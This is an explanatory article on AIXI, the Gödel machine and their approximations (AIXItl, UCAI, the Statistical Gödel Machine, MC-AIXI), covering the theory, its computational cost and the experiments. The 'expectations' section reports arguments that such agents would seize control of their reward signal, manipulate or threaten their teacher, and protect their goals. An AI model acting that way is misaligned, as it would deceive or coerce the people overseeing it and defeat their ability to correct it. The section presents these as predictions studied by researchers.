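# Running approximations of AIXI and the Gödel machine, and what the experiments showed

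## What are AIXI and the Gödel machine, and what were they expected to do?

AIXI and the Gödel machine are two mathematical designs for an optimal artificial agent. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It predicts the future by averaging over every environment a computer program could generate, giving more weight to those generated by shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber published the Gödel machine in 2003, when both men worked at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute. A Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

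No computer can run AIXI as defined, and a Gödel machine can change its own code only when it can prove the change is worthwhile, so in practice it may change very little. Researchers have therefore built more limited systems based on these designs, including approximations of AIXI that learn small games and coding agents that edit their own source code. By running these systems, researchers can test the theory's expectations about how such agents would behave.

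### The agent loop

Both designs belong to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from numerical rewards. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Rewards can be sparse. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess game in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, and an environment is a rule, possibly random, that produces the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action.

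Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent's output tape is the environment's input tape, and vice versa. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The model excludes self-modification, because the agent's actions cannot affect its own workings. It does not protect the reward, which arrives on the same tape as the observation. The agent can take actions that change how the environment produces the reward.

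### The AIXI equation

If the agent knew which program ran its environment, it could work out the best course of action by search. AIXI has to manage without that knowledge. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its choice of action at time $t$ as

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

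Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the planning horizon, the number of future steps over which the agent adds up reward. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

The letter $q$ stands for a program and $\ell(q)$ for its length in bits. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, one that can run any program, and $U(q, a_1\ldots a_{t+m})$ is its output when it runs $q$ with those actions as input. The last sum is over every program whose output matches a given string of observations and rewards, part of which has already occurred. Programs that don't reproduce that part are excluded, and AIXI learns only by excluding programs this way. The remaining programs all reproduce the past but differ in their predictions of the future.

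Each remaining program $q$ has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. Hutter traces the weights to Ockham, who preferred the simplest hypothesis, and the inclusion of every remaining program to Epicurus, who kept every hypothesis that fits the facts. Ray Solomonoff combined the two ideas in a theory of prediction in the 1960s, and AIXI extends that theory to an agent that acts. Dividing the weights by their total would turn them into probabilities, but the formula omits this step because it would not change which action scores highest.

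The square bracket holds the total reward over the horizon. To its left, the formula alternates in time order between $\max$, where the agent picks its best action, and $\sum$, where it averages over what the environment might send back. This alternation is called expectimax. Each $\max$ sits inside the sums for earlier steps, so the agent plans to choose its second action after seeing the result of its first, and its plan is a branching tree instead of a fixed list of moves. The agent carries out only the first action and then computes everything again with a longer history.

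An example with invented numbers shows what the nesting does. An agent has two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. The surviving programs make different predictions about lever B: those with 40% of the weight predict a reward of 1 on every pull, and those with the other 60% predict 0. For a single pull, A has the higher expected reward, at 0.5 against 0.4. Over ten pulls, staying with A gives 5. Starting with B gives 10 if B is the good lever. If it isn't, the agent switches to A for the other nine pulls and gets 4.5. The weighted average is 6.7, so the agent tries B. The later $\max$ operators can use what the first pull reveals, so the sum includes the value of finding out without a separate bonus for curiosity.

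The programs in the equation are deterministic, but Veness and colleagues give an equivalent form that sums over probabilistic environments $\rho$. Each environment has weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, where $K(\rho)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes $\rho$. The set of environments an agent averages over is its model class. AIXI has the largest model class that a Turing machine can express, and the approximations use smaller ones.

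If the true environment $\mu$ is computable, the expected squared error of AIXI's predictions, summed over all time, is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ whatever actions the agent takes, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\mu$. For a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 693. A mixture over a smaller model class has a similar bound, $-\ln w_\rho + D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the best member of the class, $w_\rho$ is the agent's initial weight for $\rho$, and $D$ measures how far $\rho$ is from $\mu$. If every member is a poor model, $D$ keeps growing with time and the bound guarantees little.

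An agent that predicts well can still act badly. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action fixes every later reward. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and action 0 leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In the other, the actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which environment it is in will choose hell in one of them, and no later learning can undo that. Hutter also considers a task in which only one of $N$ outputs is correct. An agent can only try the outputs in some order, so for any agent there is a version of the task in which it makes $N-1$ errors. He can therefore prove only a modest result for AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He expects AIXI to be "universally optimal" in a stronger sense, and gives arguments for this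 but no proof.

### Why nobody can compute it

The sum over programs is infinite, and for some of those programs no method can determine whether they will ever print the next symbol. This is the halting problem, and it makes exact computation impossible. Some incomputable quantities are still limit computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. A limit-computable agent could at least be approximated, and in 2012 Hutter described AIXI as limit computable.

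*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this overstates how computable AIXI is. In its usual infinite-horizon form, AIXI is not even limit computable. One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same value. It doesn't matter which one the agent then takes, but sometimes no finite computation can determine whether the values are equal or merely very close, and the provisional answer may flip back and forth for ever. The older definition of value also conditions on the agent surviving for ever, which adds a further level of incomputability. Leike and Hutter removed both problems by defining value recursively and accepting an agent that comes within some small $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. That agent is limit computable. If the agent's lifetime is finite, allowing the $\varepsilon$ is enough without the recursive definition.

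This means AIXI can still serve as an ideal, but it sets no limit on the waiting time. Planning takes a lot of computation even for an agent that knows its environment perfectly. Alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ exactly takes time proportional to $|\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{X}|^m$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible observation-reward pairs and $m$ is the horizon. With four actions, ten such pairs and a horizon of ten steps, that is $40^{10}$, or about ten thousand trillion branches. Veness and colleagues therefore treat AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour, comparable to the minimax principle in decision theory, and look elsewhere for algorithms. Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, keeps a proof of optimality, but its computation time grows as $2^l$ in the length $l$ of the policies it considers.

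### The parts of a Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts from an ordinary computer with a single life of $T$ time steps. Its memory holds a state $s$, and the software $p$ is part of that state. The goal is typically to maximise

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big],$$

the expected reward from now until the end of life, given the machine's state and that of its environment $Env$. Computation is not free here. The utility takes in the cost of every operation, including the search for proofs.

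The initial software contains a problem solver, written $e(1)$, which deals with the outside world and can be any standard reinforcement learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for reasons to replace the software. The searcher works from axioms stored in the machine's memory. These describe how the hardware changes state, the initial contents of memory (including the software), the rewards and costs, and whatever the designer knows about the environment. They also include the utility function and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The software can contain a complete description of itself for the same reason that a program can print its own source code. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 formulas refer to themselves.

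The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, because listing all proofs in order of size would take time exponential in the size of the proof. Schmidhuber calls these programs proof techniques. Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$. In phase $i$ the searcher runs every technique with $P(w)\ge 2^{-i}$ for up to $2^iP(w)$ steps, and in the next phase it doubles the budget. If some technique would find a given proof in $f$ steps, the searcher finds it in at most a constant times $f$ steps, where the constant is of the order of $1/P(w)$. A constant factor is acceptable in asymptotic terms, but for a technique with a probability of $2^{-100}$ it is about $10^{30}$. Schmidhuber hopes that the machine will rewrite its own searcher and so avoid such constants.

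A proof technique can also write a candidate rewrite into a variable named *switchprog*. This may be any program at all, and once it has control it can overwrite the problem solver, the axioms and the searcher itself. It gets control in only one way. The searcher has to prove a target theorem of the form

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),Env(t_1)\big]\;>\;u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),Env(t_1)\big].$$

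This means that, at a stated time $t_1$, handing control to *switchprog* has a higher expected utility than continuing with the present software. A built-in routine then checks that $t_1$ has not passed, sets the bit to 1 and transfers control. The machine does not need to calculate either utility, only to prove which is larger. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the few steps needed to make the change, whatever the exact utilities are.

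### In what sense a rewrite is globally optimal

Schmidhuber argues that a machine that accepts the first provable improvement does not lose the chance of a larger gain by taking a smaller one. According to his Global Optimality Theorem, for any formalisable utility function, and assuming that the axioms are consistent, executing the present *switchprog* has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

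The proof is short and depends on what happens if the bit is left at 0. The machine would keep running its present software, including the searcher, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher might still find. If a much better rewrite were likely to turn up soon, waiting would be worth more than switching, and the machine could not prove the target theorem for the present candidate.

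This result is weaker than the word "globally" suggests. It shows only that the rewrite is better than what this particular searcher would otherwise have gone on to do, given its axioms, utility function and remaining time. Better programs may exist that the searcher would never have reached. Consistent axioms are also not enough in practice, because they can still be false. A machine with a wrong description of its hardware or environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

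The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness result shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber grants that a Gödel machine must therefore ignore improvements whose value it cannot prove, and that in some environments it would never prove any rewrite useful. He replies that where no such proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This seems to dismiss the problem too quickly. Engineers often adopt changes without proof because the changes worked when they tried them, and a machine that edits itself could do the same if its designers dropped the requirement for proof.

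### One learns, the other rewrites

AIXI updates its beliefs with every observation, but the formula it uses to choose an action from its history never changes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that learning algorithms in general may behave differently after experience while still following a single policy, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history. A Gödel machine that executes a rewrite switches to a different policy, and in their terms only this counts as self-modification.

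The two designs also rest on different assumptions. AIXI assumes almost nothing about the world beyond computability, and it ignores the time and computation that thinking takes. The Gödel machine takes these into account, but its designer must write down axioms strong enough to prove something useful. The two designs can be combined. Schmidhuber suggests AIXItl as one possible initial problem solver for the Gödel machine, and describes a situation in which the machine would soon replace it. Suppose the highest reward comes from pressing a lever over and over. AIXItl begins with an enormous set-up phase that earns no reward. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine will earn more by abandoning the set-up and pressing the lever.

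### The expectations

The expectations for these agents rest partly on theorems and partly on informal argument. The best supported is that they would explore, and the lever example above shows why. Veness and colleagues say this holds only if the model class contains the true environment and computation is not the bottleneck. Hutter was less sure that planning would be enough, and in 2012 he still listed as an open question whether an agent like AIXI would need an extra reward for curiosity.

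The argument about self-modification comes from the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber writes that the machine may change even its own utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals in this way, since a goal is more likely to be met if the system's future versions still pursue it. Everitt and colleagues later worked out when that argument holds and when it fails.

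Researchers disagreed about whether AIXI would tamper with its rewards. Hutter imagined AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot and asked whether it would hack its reward system, as a person might take drugs. He answered "Likely no", because the robot would die and lose its long-term reward, though he thought it might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *delusion box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The entry is named after a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau about a device that lets an agent set its own inputs. AIXI's equation supports Yudkowsky's view, at least for an agent that can tamper and survive, because it adds up the rewards $r$ and has no term for how they came about.

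The idea that improvements build on one another has the least support. Schmidhuber shows that a proof of a target theorem covers all the later self-changes that the present one affects, so the machine needs no separate level for improving how it improves. A faster proof searcher should also find the next rewrite sooner. But the theorem concerns whether a change is worth making, and doesn't predict how fast the machine will improve. Schmidhuber also mentions environments in which the best rewrite deletes the proof searcher and leaves the machine repeating one rewarding action forever.

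In a form that experiments can bear on, the predictions are these:

- Exploration arises from planning, without anyone adding a reward for it.
- An agent modifies itself only when the change serves the goal it has at the time.
- A reward maximiser seizes control of its reward signal if it can.
- Self-improvement compounds, so that each gain makes further gains easier to find.

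## Have the versions with optimality proofs ever been run?

Nobody appears to have run either design in full. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published account of AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, choosing actions by the procedure he defined, or of a Gödel machine proving that a non-trivial rewrite of its own code would be useful and then carrying it out. Researchers have produced theorems, some partial code, and one system that keeps the outline of a Gödel machine but replaces the proofs with statistics.

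AIXItl is completely specified, and the obstacle to running it is the amount of computation it needs. The proofs a Gödel machine needs are hard to find for any realistic task, and a theorem of logic rules out one kind of proof that would often be useful to a self-rewriting machine.

### How AIXItl chooses an action

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 paper that introduced AIXI, also considers whether a time-limited, computable version could equal or beat every program that takes at most $t$ steps per action. An agent that is itself limited to $t$ steps may not be able to do this, so Hutter aimed for one that takes a constant multiple of $t$.

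Hutter's first version restricted AIXI's model class to environment programs that are short and fast, and planned over them by expectimax. It does at least as well as any agent that knows the environment and searches by brute force in the same way. Hutter thought this guarantee had no practical interest. In chess, it means beating a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit, which plays very poorly. He therefore limited the agent's policies instead of the environments.

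In AIXItl, a policy program produces two outputs in each cycle $k$: an action $y_k$ and a number $w_k$. The number is a claim about how much reward the program will collect up to the horizon if it stays in control. Picking the program with the highest claim would be useless if programs could print any number they liked. Hutter admits only those with a proof that, in every cycle and after every possible history,

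$$w_k\;\le\;V_k^{p\xi}.$$

Here $V_k^{p\xi}$ is the expected reward of policy $p$ under AIXI's full mixture of environments, $\xi$. In his words, the program "never overrates itself".

The true value $V_k^{p\xi}$ is incomputable, but a program can approximate it from below by running more and more environment programs for longer and longer and adding up the weighted rewards. If rewards are never negative, the program can stop at any point and print the total so far as its claimed value without overstating the true value. The claimed value is 0 if the program can't justify a positive one.

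The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and check which ones are proofs, in a fixed formal logic, that some program never overstates its value. Keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Give each remaining program a time limit. If it has no answer after $t$ steps in a cycle, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything.
4. Run all the programs on the history so far, letting each continue from its earlier work.
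5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 4.

Suppose three programs survive the first two steps. The first outputs "go left" with a claimed reward of 3, and the second outputs "go right" with a claimed reward of 5. The third outputs "wait", which would earn 9, but its claimed reward is only 2 because no higher claim can be justified. AIXItl goes right because that action has the highest claimed reward. It may follow a different program in the next cycle.

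### What the optimality theorem covers

Hutter's theorem compares AIXItl with every program that is at most $l$ bits long, takes at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of honesty no longer than $l_P$ bits. AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than every such program, meaning that its claim is at least as high as the other program's in every cycle and after every history. The theorem ranks agents by the reward they can justify in advance, which may be far below the reward they would earn. In the example above, AIXItl satisfies the theorem but does not choose the best action.

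Hutter lists as one limit of the result that a program may produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. He doubts that good decisions can be entirely separate from justification, but he grants that the justification may not translate into a usable estimate of reward. For example, a neural network trained to play chess comes with no proof about its expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments, so AIXItl would have to exclude it or set its claimed reward to 0, however well it plays.

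Some programs also never overstate their value, but no proof of this exists, or only one longer than $l_P$ bits. Because control can pass from one program to another between cycles, each must be able to take over a situation that other programs created. Hutter compares this to continuing a stranger's chess game. He expects little trouble when a task divides into separate episodes, since a better program can then take over between them.

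### What it would cost

There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and each may run for $t$ steps, so choosing one action takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l=100$ and $t=1{,}000$, that is about $1.3\times10^{33}$ steps. A computer performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action.

A hundred bits is also very little space for a policy, about twelve characters of ordinary text. Each bit added to $l$ doubles the time, so cutting $l$ to 30 would reduce the time to about 18 minutes on a machine that performs a billion steps a second, but 30 bits is less than four characters.

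The set-up takes even longer. Checking all the candidate proofs takes on the order of $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$ steps, and Hutter expects $l_P$ to be much larger than $l$, because a proof about a program usually has to be much longer than the program. If $l_P$ is 1,000 bits, which is very short for a proof, the set-up takes about $10^{307}$ steps. AIXItl only has to do this once, but it earns no reward until the set-up is finished.

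Hutter's discussion of encryption illustrates how much computation AIXItl's set-up can require. Suppose an agent receives a public key and a message encrypted with it. AIXI needs very few observations to learn to decrypt, because a short program can do it by finding the key's prime factors. That program is extremely slow, but AIXI ignores computation time. In theory, AIXItl could also find the factors once during set-up, but no feasible set-up time would be long enough.

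He concluded that a direct implementation is possible "at best" for toy environments. He suggested replacing blind enumeration with genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers, but expected that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing universality would be very difficult. The survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also calls the computation impossible in practice and adds that $l$ would have to grow without limit for AIXItl to reproduce AIXI.

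Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as $l$, $t$ and $l_P$ grow. But Leike and Hutter's result on limit computability implies that no computable series of agents can settle on exactly AIXI's actions in every case. Such a series can at best come close to AIXI in value.

### Katayama's variants without a length limit

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, proposed a family of agents called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). He names three obstacles to computing AIXI: some programs never end, the sum over programs is infinite, and the calculation uses real numbers with infinitely many digits. A limit on the programs' running time deals with the first obstacle and a limit on their length deals with the second, but UCAI uses neither limit.

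To prevent infinite loops, Katayama writes the environments in a language whose programs always terminate, such as a typed lambda calculus. Such a language cannot express every computable function, but it can simulate a Turing machine with any given timeout. Katayama argues that this is enough, because an environment only has to finish its response to one action, and a longer computation can continue over many interactions.

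The infinite sum is manageable because longer programs have less weight. Suppose the short programs give action A a value of 0.62 and action B a value of 0.55, and all the remaining programs together could change either value by at most 0.01. The agent can then choose A without running the rest. UCAI computes the values digit by digit and stops when the digits show which action has the higher value. It uses the digits −1, 0 and 1 because in ordinary binary a late carry can leave even the first digit undecided forever.

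Katayama's first theorem shows that UCAI can compute the value of each action to any precision. It may still be unable to choose between actions that are exactly tied, a problem Leike and Hutter had also encountered. For his second theorem, Katayama lowers each program's weight by a tiny random fraction, for example less than one part in $2^{64}$. Ties then have probability zero, so the agent's choice is computable with probability 1.

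The claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl is open to question. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the environment programs. In the algorithm that Hutter's theorem covers, $l$ and $t$ limit the policies instead. Each policy must not overstate its own value, and that value is still defined by the unrestricted mixture of environments. Katayama's comparison fits the earlier version of AIXItl, which Hutter had set aside.

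UCAI is also no easier to run. It keeps AIXI's computationally demanding expectimax and has to simulate the environment many times for each action. Stopping early saves some of this work, but Katayama writes that how much it saves is unpredictable. He suggests that an agent with a deadline should act on the digits it has computed by then. He proved theorems but reported no experiments. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* concludes that his variant has the same problem with computation time as AIXItl.

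### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine avoids AIXItl's long set-up, because it can act while it looks for proofs. The difficulty lies in its axioms.

In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the hardware's instruction pointer, the number that marks the next instruction, goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps. In another, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a particular two-bit input is 11. A designer can, at least in principle, describe the hardware and the rewards completely in this way.

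The environment is harder to describe. The axioms restrict it to a set $M$ of probability distributions. This set may contain every computable distribution, or only those in which each input fully reveals the state of the environment. If $M$ is very large, the true environment is probably in it, but the machine can prove little about the effect of any particular rewrite. A smaller $M$ makes proofs easier but makes the axioms more likely to be false.

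The machine must also prove a theorem that refers to its own state at a future time $t_1$, while the search for the proof keeps changing that state. Finding such a proof is not trivial, although checking a finished one is, because Schmidhuber's design allows only six instructions to alter a proof and none of them can insert an incorrect theorem.

Bas Steunebrink and Jürgen Schmidhuber have tried most directly to implement a Gödel machine. Their 2011 paper, *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, draws on their experience building a virtual machine that could run a first Gödel machine written in self-referential code. They refined the original design and described how different ways of organising the proof search lead to a family of machines.

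The 2012 chapter *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* concentrates on self-reflection, a program's access to its own code and running state. It starts from the lambda calculus and works up to an interpreter that can interpret itself. It provides a platform and a detailed account of how a program could inspect itself. Neither publication appears to report a non-trivial rewrite that the machine proved useful.

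### Why a machine has trouble trusting its successor's proofs

Even a machine with good axioms and a fast proof searcher faces a logical obstacle. Suppose it reasons in a formal theory $T$ and is to replace itself with a better version that also acts on proofs in $T$. It can't check all of the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor is meant to find them. It could avoid checking them if it could rely on the general principle that whatever $T$ proves is true.

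A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. For a statement $\varphi$, let $\Box\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ is provable in $T$. Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Now take $\varphi$ to be the false statement $0=1$. If $T$ could prove "if $0=1$ is provable, then $0=1$", it could also prove $0=1$ and would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

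The machine can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker theory, because $T$ may be able to prove that everything provable in the weaker theory is true. But the successor faces the same problem and has to give the next version a still weaker theory. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the "Löbian obstacle" in a 2013 paper on self-modifying agents.

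Some rewrites avoid the problem. The lever-pressing program in Schmidhuber's example proves nothing, so the old machine doesn't have to rely on any future proofs. The obstacle affects rewrites in which the new version keeps proving things and rewriting itself, and these are of most interest for continuing self-improvement.

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar dealt with part of this problem in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They implemented a principle of the form "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" in HOL4, a program that checks every step of a proof in higher-order logic. Their work assumes that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove there is one.

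The assumption lets HOL4 construct a model of its own logic, a mathematical structure in which the logic's statements are true or false. Anything provable in the logic is true in that model. Fallenstein and Kumar's software then proves that a given statement $\varphi$ has the same meaning inside the model and outside it, so if $\varphi$ is provable, it is true outside the model as well. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the system that accepts the proofs has an assumption that the system producing them lacks.

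They also described an extension that uses an infinite series of large cardinals, intended for verifying systems that replace themselves. Their result shows that a theorem prover can do this kind of reasoning in practice, but it did not include an agent that used the reasoning to rewrite itself.

### A statistical test in place of proof

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued in *SGM* that formal proofs of improvement are unattainable in machine learning, where results vary with random factors such as the order of the training data. Their Statistical Gödel Machine instead accepts a change when repeated trials show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the changed version is better than the current one.

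In this system, a proposer suggests a change, and a test procedure trains the current and changed versions from the same random seeds and records the difference in score for each seed. A gate then accepts or rejects the change based on these paired results. In the experiments, the changes were preset or random adjustments to training settings, and the system did not rewrite its own code or the gate. It resembles a Gödel machine only in requiring every change to pass a strict test.

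One version of that test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded measurements is likely to lie from its true value. With $n$ paired differences between $a$ and $b$, an average of $\hat\mu$ and an allowed error probability of $\delta$, the gate accepts only if

$$\hat\mu-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\;>\;0.$$

The left-hand side is a lower bound on the true gain, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

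A machine that tests many changes will eventually accept a bad one by chance, and the error then stays in the system. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget, $\delta=0.1$ in their main experiments, and divide it among the rounds. Round $t$ of $B$ receives

$$\delta_t=\frac{\delta}{t\,H_B},\qquad H_B=1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1B.$$

With six rounds, the first receives about 0.041 and the sixth about 0.007. The shares add up to 0.1, so the chance of ever accepting a harmful change is at most 10% if the test's assumptions hold.

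Most proposals fail a first screening that takes little compute, so using part of the budget on them is wasteful. Wu and colleagues also tried dividing the budget only among proposals that reach confirmation, a second stage that takes more compute. To test this, they artificially raised a proposal's accuracy by 4 percentage points at that stage. The new schedule accepted the improvement at its first confirmation and used 0.075 of the budget, while the old schedule used 0.039 and accepted nothing.

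The gate's default test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by $1+X$ after each pair, where $X$ is the difference rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The gate accepts a change when the score reaches 10, because the chance of that ever happening is at most 10% if no change is an improvement. In the published algorithm, however, the score carries over from one proposal to the next. Once a real improvement has pushed it past 10, a slightly harmful change could pass because of the earlier evidence.

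### The image experiments and their revision

Wu and colleagues tried ten changes to the training settings of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The gate accepted only the sixth, which altered two settings, weight decay and EMA decay. They reported that, with 30 seeds and 60 passes through the data, accuracy rose from 56.05% to 61.56%, a gain of 5.51 percentage points with a lower bound of +0.31.

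On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, the gate accepted no changes. One change to how the system blended training images seemed to gain 2.9 points in screening, which used 4 seeds and 50 passes. In confirmation, which used 12 seeds and 120 passes, it lost 4.03 points, scoring 72.62% against the current version's 76.65%. The reported lower bound of −1.91 must be on a rescaled measure, because a lower bound cannot lie above the average. The reversal supports using a second round of testing, since a system that relied on screening alone would have kept a harmful change.

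The CIFAR-100 result has not held up as well. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues report that the average gain across the 30 matched pairs was 1.538 points, and that the 5.51 figure came from a different baseline. There was already a sign of this in the original results, which list the current version at 57.45% after the accepted change, well below 61.56%.

The revision also stops counting two other acceptances as certified, one on the simpler CIFAR-10 images and one in a lunar-landing game, because their reported lower bounds are negative. It includes ImageNet-100 runs, one of which adopted changes in rounds 6 and 21, but treats them as exploratory.

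With 30 pairs and $\delta=0.1$, Hoeffding's formula subtracts about 39 points from the average gain, because the difference between two accuracies can lie anywhere from −100 to +100 points. Neither 5.51 nor 1.538 would come close to passing such a test. Certifying a gain of a few points would require far more trials or a justified narrower range for the differences.

In the revision's simulations, Wu and colleagues compared a total error budget of 5% with a rule that allowed a 5% error in every test, running 2,000 histories in each setting. When the largest available gain was 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1, 3.95% of histories under the per-test rule included at least one accepted change that was not an improvement. The total budget reduced this to 0.15%, but also cut the number of real improvements accepted per history from 1.30 to 0.32.

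The loss grows with time because later tests receive smaller shares of the error budget. With at most 512 observations per test, the chance of confirming a real gain of 0.10 falls from 23.6% at the first confirmation to 4.6% at the tenth and 1.0% at the fortieth. Wu and colleagues prove that in this setting, with any fixed limit on observations per test, the machine will almost surely accept only finitely many changes even if it runs for ever. The theorem gives no useful estimate of when the machine will stop accepting changes. A machine could avoid this by collecting ever more evidence for each later change or by accepting a higher total risk of error.

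## How does MC-AIXI work, and what did it learn to do?

Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI, an agent that chooses each action within seconds on a workstation. They kept the structure of AIXI's equation but replaced its two unmanageable parts with fast algorithms. This meant giving up AIXItl's general proof of optimality and accepting guarantees that hold only for a limited range of environments.

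MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), which averages the predictions of all variable-length context models up to a fixed depth. It replaces exact planning with ρUCT, a tree search that samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Without being given the rules, it learned to play close to optimally in eight small games and mazes.

### Predicting one bit at a time

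MC-AIXI stores its history as a string of bits. In a game called Tiger, for example, an action takes 2 bits, an observation takes 2 and a reward takes 7, so each cycle adds 11 bits. The agent predicts the 9 observation and reward bits one at a time.

The basic predictor only counts. Suppose the agent has been in a certain situation before, and the next bit was 0 on $a$ occasions and 1 on $b$ occasions. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, named after two information theorists, gives the probability that the next bit is 1 as

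$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

With no data, the estimated probability of a one is 1/2. After three ones and one zero, it is 3.5/5, or 0.7. Adding 1/2 to each count keeps the estimate from ever reaching 0 or 1, and has less effect as the counts grow.

The agent also needs a rule for which past occasions count as the same situation. A prediction suffix tree is such a rule, and it reads the history backwards from the latest bit. For example, a small tree might use one pair of counts if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, it would check the bit before that and use one of two other pairs. This tree has three leaves, each with its own estimator. The depth $D$ is the largest number of bits that any tree may look back.

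Nobody knows in advance which tree suits an environment, so CTW averages over all of them. There are 26 trees of depth 3 or less and 458,330 of depth 5 or less. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for five of their nine tasks, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits. CTW still computes the exact average, because the trees share their parts. It keeps counts at every node of one full tree and combines them from the bottom up:

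$$P_w^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{kt}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}.$$

Here $P_{kt}^{n}$ is the probability that a single estimator at node $n$ assigns to all the bits seen in that context. The product $P_w^{n0}P_w^{n1}$ is the corresponding probability if the tree splits the context in two by looking one bit further back. Each gets half the weight. At maximum depth the tree can't split further, so $P_w^n$ equals $P_{kt}^n$.

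A depth of 1 is enough to show the effect. Suppose the history starts with 0 and continues 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A tree with a single estimator, which ignores earlier bits, gives those six bits a probability of about 0.0049. A tree that uses the previous bit has one estimator for bits that follow a 0, which are all ones, and another for bits that follow a 1, which are all zeros. Each estimator gives its three bits a probability of 0.3125, and the product is about 0.098, which is 20 times as high. The two trees started with equal weight, so the second now has 20/21 of the total. It gives a probability of 0.875 that the next bit is 1, while the first tree gives 0.5, so the mixture's prediction is about 0.857.

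Repeating the half-and-half rule at every node gives each tree $M$ a prior weight of $2^{-\Gamma_D(M)}$, where $\Gamma_D(M)$ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at depth $D$. The three-leaf tree described above has five nodes, so with $D=3$ it starts with a weight of 1/32. Small trees therefore start with more weight, as short programs do in AIXI, with tree size replacing Kolmogorov complexity.

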